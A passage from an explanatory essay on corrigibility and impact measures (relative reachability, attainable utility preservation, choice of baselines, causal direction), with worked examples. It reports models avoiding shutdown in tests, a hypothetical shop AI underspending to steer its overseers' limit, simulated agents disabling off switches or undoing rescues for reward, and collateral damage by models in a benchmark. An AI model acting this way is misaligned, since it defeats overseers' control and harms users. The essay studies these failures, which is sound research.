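The shop could resolve the disagreement between the operators and the AI by drawing the diagram at a finer time scale. With a separate variable for each day's limit, the path from Monday's spending through Tuesday's limit is obvious to both. Farquhar and colleagues already work this way, giving each delicate variable a separate node at every time step and removing the AI's influence on all the later ones. They warn that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effect along chosen paths, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Someone also has to choose a short enough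 step and include the right variables.

Another remedy is to **test behaviour** without trying to find the AI's diagram. Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility, called shutdown instructability, by three conditions:

- the AI always shuts down when someone tells it to;
- it ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping;
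- shutting it down does no harm on average.

They prove that an AI that meets all three does no harm on average. They chose a definition based on behaviour partly because testing it doesn't require access to the AI's internals.

Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, that rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of the resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more flexible test that replays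 recordings of AI agents at work and inserts shutdown requests at different points.

The shop's AI could pass tests like these, because it never exceeds its limit and might stop as soon as anyone told it to. The operators could test for steering by announcing that Tuesday's limit will be £100 whatever happens. If the AI then spends £100 on Monday instead of £80, it was probably holding back to get a higher limit. This test works even if the AI doesn't represent the limit as a separate variable, as long as it believes the announcement and can work out the effect on Tuesday's profit. But the operators have to suspect that the AI is steering the limit.

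Developers might also avoid relying on the AI's causal model. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an AI accepts requests to shut down and neither causes nor prevents them. The method allows model-free training, in which an AI learns which actions lead to reward without learning a model of its surroundings.

The remaining remedy is to train the AI to use human concepts, including the ordinary concept of manipulation. It might then recognise that underspending to win a higher limit manipulates the operators, even if no one had drawn the right diagram. Byrnes accepts that people achieve a great deal despite flawed intuitions, but he fears that a capable AI would plan with its accurate model of people and leave the human concept unused. An engineer does something similar when plotting a course to the moon, setting aside the intuition that the moon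 follows them home at night and using a different model. Byrnes adds that people who are good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership rather than manipulation. One reader replied that people could judge the difficult cases themselves if they told the AI to report anything they might consider manipulative.

Byrnes writes about future AI systems that learn and form motives in a brain-like way, and declines to comment on language models. Language models already learn human concepts from text, but they don't always use what they have learned, as Yamin and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4o on stories.

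## What would a different causal direction do to impact measures?

Developers who ask a robot to carry a box across a room are unlikely to list everything it shouldn't break on the way. An impact measure is a penalty meant to cover what they leave out. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual form as

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state).

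Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that distance. Ideally, the robot would walk around a vase to avoid the penalty but still break eggs if someone asked for an omelette.

If an AI has a causal direction wrong, it might count something it didn't affect as part of its impact, or overlook something it did affect. How easily this can happen depends on the impact measure.

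### Reachable states and attainable goals

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object that breaking one vase would then cost as much as breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. They propose relative reachability:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

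The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. The current state is c and the baseline state is b. R(x; y) measures how easily the AI can get from x to y. In the simplest version, R is the AI's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x. In another version, R also falls with the number of steps. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability relative to the baseline, and gains for some states don't offset losses for others.

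Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the AI could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

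and the AI maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

SCALE is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Suppose an AI could expect 10 and 6 on two goals if it did nothing, and 8 and 7 if it moved a crate. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and SCALE is 16, so with λ at 0.67, moving the crate reduces the task reward by about 0.13.

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because avoiding shutdown makes an AI better able to achieve most goals. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents penalised only for decreases disabled an off switch when the penalty compared the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout.

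Both methods require the AI to know what happens after each of its actions and what happens if it does nothing. Richens and colleagues studied this kind of transition model, which leaves some causal arrows between other variables undetermined. A person and an AI could therefore disagree about whether one light affects another and still calculate the same penalty, as long as they agreed on what the AI's actions do to both lights.

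### What counts as doing nothing

The easiest baseline is the state of the world when the AI started, because it requires no causal knowledge. But it makes the AI responsible for everything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An AI with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to prevent it from being eaten, which would have changed the starting state irreversibly.

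The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the AI had done nothing from the start. Using this baseline removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, but it can give the AI a reason to undo a good result. In another simulation, the AI earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under most versions of the penalty, the AI collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing.

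Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the AI has no reason to put it back.

However, doing nothing can be harmful. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the AI would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

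### Delayed effects and offsetting

The stepwise baseline can miss effects that take time. When an AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the next baseline already includes the breakage. Turner and colleagues give a similar example with an off switch. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step. An AI that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1 point. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 250 points with the discount factor they used.

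The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each option and compare the results. With this addition, Turner and colleagues' method passed all five of their simulated tests. A version that learned its Q-values by trial and error, without a model for simulating the future, failed the off-switch test. But Lindner and colleagues note that if the simulated AI must do nothing after its first action, it can jump but can't prepare to land.

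The time at which the AI measures its impact still matters. Widening a bathtub's drain makes the outflow jump and then return to its old value, so a penalty on outflow alone would be zero if the AI measured only after the water level had settled.

The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to undo damage. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example in which an AI opens the front door to go shopping, and wind could then knock over a vase inside. If the AI is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards. They suggest using a causal graph to determine which effects the AI may undo. It should leave alone whatever the completed task causes, such as a vase staying intact when the task was to rescue it, but may undo other effects of its actions, such as the open door.

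This proposal does depend on the direction of the arrows. If the AI's graph had an arrow from "shopping done" to "door open", perhaps because the two occur together in its records, closing the door would look like undoing a result of the task, so the AI would leave the door open and the vase at risk.

### A pump and the rain

An AI can confuse evidence with effects. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, and a building's caretakers run a basement pump on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones. The AI learns from their records and takes over the pump, but it can't see the weather. Its impact measure includes any change in the probability of rain.

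The pump ran on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34 percent of days in the records. The AI could use them in two ways:

| | Probability of rain, treating the action as evidence | Probability of rain, treating the action as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.794 | 0.3 |
| Pump off | 0.03 / 0.66 = 0.045 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.749 | 0 |

An AI that treats its action as evidence penalizes turning on the pump as if that made rain about 75 percentage points more likely, and it might let the basement flood to avoid the penalty. An AI whose causal graph has an arrow from pump to rain makes the same mistake, and that graph fits the records as well as the correct one does. Attainable utility preservation, which measures effects on goals instead, has the same problem. If one of the extra goals is worth 1 point on a dry day, its expected value is 0.206 with the pump on and 0.955 with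 it off, so the penalty is 0.749.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the pump empties into a neighbour's garden and floods it. If the AI's graph had an arrow from the flooded garden to the pump, as though the caretakers ran the pump because they saw the flood, the AI would conclude that pumping doesn't affect the garden and would assign no penalty for the flood.

The AI would not make the error about rain if it could see whether it was raining, because the pump would then give it no further information about rain. It would also avoid the error if it learned by switching the pump on and off at random. Turner and colleagues' AIs explored at random for their first 4,000 rounds of training, so they were unlikely to make this kind of mistake. The risk is greater for a system that learns from records of people's actions and can't see what those people were responding to.

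The same distinction affects a proposal for dealing with chaos. A robot's slightest movement may eventually change the weather, so comparing one exact future with another makes every action appear to have a large impact. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state given the AI's actions with its probability given the baseline actions. "Given" has to refer to an intervention here, or the AI will again count rain as an effect of the pump.

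### Impact incentives

Carey's impact incentives cover any influence an AI tends to have on a variable, including side effects. One can often rule them out from a causal influence diagram alone, without knowing any probabilities, because a decision can't influence a variable unless a directed path leads from the decision to that variable (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*). For example, a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online can affect attendance, but not how many students are ill.

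Reversing an arrow can therefore change whether the diagram allows any impact at all. If the arrow runs from rain to pump, the diagram rules out any impact of the pump on rain, but it allows one if the arrow is reversed. However, a path doesn't show how large an effect is, and *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) leaves measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. So a diagram can show which variables to check, but it can't replace an impact penalty.

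### Counting changed variables

Another approach penalises changes in the features that describe the world. The penalty can then depend on the choice of variables, even if everyone agrees on what the AI did. As an invented example, let X and Y be the printing machine's two digits, and let Z be 1 if they differ. Any two of these variables describe the same four states. Suppose the penalty is the number of variables that change.

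| Action | Penalty using X and Y | Penalty using X and Z | Penalty using Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip X, keep Y | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flip Y, keep X | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flip both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each description penalizes a different action the most. Changing λ can't fix this, because it scales all the penalties in a column by the same factor.

Lindner and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an early impact measure, stressed the need for meaningful features that aren't too fine-grained. But an advanced AI might predict better by changing its own features, and its designers would then no longer control how fine-grained they were.

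### Do states and goals avoid the choice?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation don't count variables, so they avoid this problem when two descriptions distinguish exactly the same states. Renaming the state "X = 1, Y = 0" as "X = 1, Z = 1" doesn't change what the AI can reach from it or the reward that a given goal assigns to it.

It fails when the descriptions distinguish different states. Suppose an AI can break a vase but can't mend it, and can otherwise move from any state to any other. Using the simplest version of relative reachability, the penalty for breaking the vase is the fraction of states in which it is intact:

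| States the AI distinguishes | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|
| Intact, broken | 1/2 |
| Nine positions of an intact vase, broken | 9/10 |
| Intact, nine arrangements of the pieces | 1/10 |
| None that involve the vase | 0 |

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states more than others, and suggest learning weights for them from human feedback. They also suggest using a set of representative states, because the full calculation is impractical outside simple simulations. Either would help, but someone would still have to decide which distinctions between states matter.

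Turner and colleagues got encouraging results from using many goals. For each extra goal, they gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and as few as five such goals were enough to prevent side effects in their simulations. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others. Breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with making every product that needs it. But the states in their simulations already recorded whether a crate was stuck in a corner or a person was in the way. If an AI represents an intact vase and a broken one as the same state, no goal defined on its states can reward keeping the vase intact.

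Both methods also measure what the AI can do, which may differ from what people can do. If a tall robot moves someone's medicine to a high shelf, the robot can take it down again. The simplest version of relative reachability would therefore give no penalty, even if the person could no longer reach the medicine.

### Harm outside the AI's model

An AI may also measure a variable that is close to the one people care about but not the same. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. It could get every causal direction right and still do this, because its impact measure doesn't include toxicity.

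An impact measure may still count such harm if it affects something the AI represents. If the waste killed fish and the AI had a goal involving fish, attainable utility preservation could penalise the release. This requires the AI's model to include a causal arrow from the waste to the fish deaths, and without that arrow the measure would miss the harm again.

Another option is to replace the extra goals with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models, as Overman and Bayati (2026) do in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. These overseers could notice harms that the acting AI doesn't represent. By contrast, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes low impact among five objectives in strict order of priority, and measures it with a version of attainable utility preservation based on the AI's beliefs. If those beliefs included an arrow from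 pump to rain, the penalty would presumably include the rain.

AI systems might also learn which changes are irreversible from the order in which they observe events. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2021. Some video models can tell whether a film is playing forwards or backwards, which suggests that this information is learnable. But an AI that knows broken vases don't mend themselves may still not know whether its own action broke one.

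Recent tests of language models avoid some of these difficulties by checking whether the user authorised each change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks and found collateral damage in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The damage depended on the state of the records as well as the wording of the request. For instance, an instruction to cancel a meeting with Sam is riskier if the calendar contains two such meetings. Permission is a more practical baseline than inaction for office work, because a program can check each change to the records without a causal graph. A check limited to those records would still miss effects outside them, such as what someone does after receiving an email meant for somebody else.
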